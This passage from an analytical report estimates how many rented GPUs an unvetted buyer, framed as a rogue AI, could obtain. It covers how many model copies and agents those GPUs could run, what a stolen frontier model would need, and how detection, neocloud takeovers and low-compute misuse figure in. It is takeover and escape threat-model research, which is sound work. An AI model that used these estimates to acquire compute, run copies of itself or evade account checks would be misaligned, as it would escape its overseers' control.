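| $10 million, three months | 136 (16–1,088), supply | 544 (64–1,690), supply |

On the first day, supply limits every buyer. A buyer with $10 million who finds 72 H100s spends about $4,700 on them that day and can't spend the rest. Over a month, a buyer with $100,000 can afford 51 H100s. In the middle case, that buyer could have found them even during the shortage, so money would have been the limit.

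Market conditions matter most to a buyer with about $1 million to spend in a month. In the middle case, that buyer gets four times as many GPUs in December as in March. Raising the budget to $10 million adds no GPUs in either month, because sellers already limit how many the buyer can rent.

These figures assume that every GPU runs for the whole period. A buyer who adds machines at a steady pace over three months pays for about half as many GPU-hours to reach the same final number of GPUs, so a buyer with $1 million could end with around 340 H100s running instead of 169. Most of the totals are well below the 758 H100s at which the US export rule of November 2026 begins to apply to Chinese customers. Only a buyer with $10 million would exceed that threshold, and only under the high supply values.

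The ranges are very wide, and the weakest inputs are the guesses about how many GPUs a seller would rent to a stranger for a month or more. Doubling those guesses doubles every total that is limited by supply. Trying to rent eight nodes instead of one machine in a purchase test would narrow the ranges more than adding another price index.

### How many copies of a model that could run

One copy of the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, at half a byte per parameter, just fits on a node of eight H100s. With the December estimate of 272 H100s for a month, a buyer could run 34 copies if all of the GPUs come in complete nodes. If only half do, the buyer could run 17 copies and use the remaining GPUs for smaller models.

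An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so eight of them need about 19 milliseconds to read the model's 500 gigabytes of weights. Each pass can produce one token for every agent on the node, so each agent can generate at most about 54 tokens per second. A speed of 30 tokens per second, as in Artificial Analysis' test, is therefore realistic.

If each node could serve about 11 agents, as a node of H200s did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in that test, 34 nodes would run about 370 agents and produce nearly a billion tokens a day. The real number could be higher or lower, since the model is different and the H100 has less and slower memory than the H200. Each agent would cost about $2 an hour at the October price, so an agent that had to cover its own costs would need to earn at least that much per hour, 24 hours a day.

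For about the same money, newer hardware could run many more agents. The 272 H100s cost $537,000 a month. A GB300 rack with 72 GPUs would cost about $562,000 a month at the B300's November price of $10.85 per GPU-hour. At the rate Nvidia reached for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with its own tuning, the rack could run about 4,100 agents. But an unvetted buyer would have to find someone willing to rent a whole rack to a stranger.

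A stolen frontier model could be far harder to run. The 2024 discussion included a rough calculation for a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters, at one byte each, split over 20 nodes. If each node passes 32 kilobytes to the next for each token, a connection of one gigabyte per second can carry about 30,000 tokens per second, or 15,000 after halving for inefficiency. Each node would then use only 20–25% of its computing power, but the setup would probably work.

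One copy of that model needs 160 H100s with reasonably fast links between them, which in practice means renting all 160 from one seller. Even the high estimate for three months is only 128 per seller. Renting more from other sellers would hardly help, because connections between data centers are usually much slower. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter would reduce the requirement to about 64 H100s. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so it is unclear how close either figure is to what a leading model needs.

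All of these amounts are a tiny share of the world's AI hardware. About 50 million H100-equivalents are installed, so 272 H100s are about one in 184,000 and 2,176 are about one in 23,000.

### Is that a lot?

Participants in the 2024 discussion disagreed about whether society could keep computing power away from a rogue AI. One argued that it would be extremely difficult because GPUs, from gaming cards to H100s, are scattered around the world, nobody tracks them, and people can buy or rent them from many sellers with "extremely minimal KYC". The AI could also find human helpers. To deny it any GPUs at all, governments would have to control purchases that thousands of people make every day, and a few countries with looser rules could undo the effort. The participant compared the problem to eliminating hacker groups, which often survive determined attempts to shut them down.

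But this participant explicitly did not claim that a rogue AI could get 5% or more of the world's GPUs, and predicted that the AI's position would get worse as companies and governments handled new chips more carefully.

Five percent of today's stock would be 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Renting them at $2.74 an hour each would cost $164 million a day, and the total is more than a thousand times the high estimate for a month. So the concession is easy to accept, and an anonymous renter would be unable to get even a much smaller share.

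Another participant thought that paying for computing power was relatively easy to stop, although crime in general was hard to stop. A rogue AI operation becomes easier to detect as it grows, because more agents do more things that somebody might notice. It would have far less computing power than the leading AI companies and would struggle to keep up with their progress. If governments could agree to slow down AI development, they could presumably also agree to cut off most of a rogue AI's hardware.

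Market evidence from 2026 indicates that scarcity and account limits also restrict how much a buyer can rent. Detection, which the formula leaves out, reduces how much the buyer can keep. If sellers closed a fifth of unvetted accounts each month, only about half of the original accounts would remain after three months (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The real rate is unknown, but it is probably much lower than a fifth for a customer who pays on time and causes no complaints.

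Much of the disagreement is about how much hardware a rogue AI would need. One that only needs to survive could do so on one node, and there is very little evidence that sellers reliably prevent strangers from renting one. If it needs thousands of GPUs to do serious damage, the second participant's position is much stronger. The estimates fall between these cases, at tens to hundreds of H100s for a buyer with money and some patience.

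A third participant worried about a combination of the two cases. Even a modest number of capable rogue AIs could make it harder to slow down AI development, because governments would hesitate to hold back AI companies while the rogue AIs kept improving. This argument requires a rogue AI to improve itself on a few hundred GPUs, though not to overtake the leading companies now. That improvement would be slow, since training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of GPUs.

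### Taking over a cloud instead of renting from it

None of these limits applies to an AI that breaks into a provider and uses its machines without paying. Ilya Sutskever warned of such takeovers on September 1, 2026, and *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos et al.) reproduces his warning. He said neoclouds had limited cybersecurity and urged them to strengthen it greatly, with help from every company that has strong cyber models.

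Sutskever was responding to SemiAnalysis' accounts of testing neoclouds' defenses. SemiAnalysis published a separate article, *most neoclouds suck at security*, before its full ranking, partly because security programs at Anthropic and OpenAI were finding new vulnerabilities.

A takeover removes the budget and the limit for unvetted customers from the formula. A neocloud with 20,000 GPUs has about nine times as many as the high estimate for a month's renting, but if customers are using 95% of them, only 1,000 are free. An intruder that took more than 1,000 would interrupt the work of paying customers, who would complain quickly. One that used only idle GPUs might keep its access longer, though it would have to give them up whenever customers wanted them. A takeover could therefore provide 20,000 GPUs briefly or perhaps 1,000 for longer.

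No such takeover is publicly known. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, both of which AI agents have done, from full escape, which remains hypothetical but may be close. Taking over a neocloud to run copies would combine a break-in with an escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had already shown that they could break into a company's systems, so Sutskever's warning deserves to be taken seriously. Stricter customer checks would not prevent such a takeover, because the intruder would not be a customer.

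### Harms that need very little hardware

For some kinds of misuse, the size of the estimate hardly matters. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He based each simulated campaign on a real one and broke it down into the text, images and audio an attacker would have to generate. He then measured the computing needed to generate each kind on a V100, an Nvidia data-center chip several generations old, and varied uncertain details such as message length and image resolution.

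A single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip could handle most of the simulated cases. Ten V100s would cover even the upper estimate for every campaign, and someone could buy them secondhand for thousands of dollars. By Nvidia's published specifications, ten V100s match about 1.3 H100s in 16-bit computing speed and 2.7 H100s in memory speed. A buyer with $100,000 could rent 17 H100s for three months, many times what any of these campaigns needs.

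Puri's calculations assume models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and he acknowledges that such models may not yet be good enough to carry out every campaign. But they are improving quickly. In his data on more than 5,000 open models, the model size needed to reach one benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. Benchmark scores can exaggerate how useful a model is, but separate experiments have found that small models are persuasive and that their synthetic voices are hard to recognize.

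Governments can't solve this by lowering the computing-power threshold for their rules. The ordinary workloads Puri examined, such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and training recommendation systems, all needed more computing power than the harmful campaigns. A threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate work, and it would still miss anyone who owns a suitable computer and doesn't need to rent.
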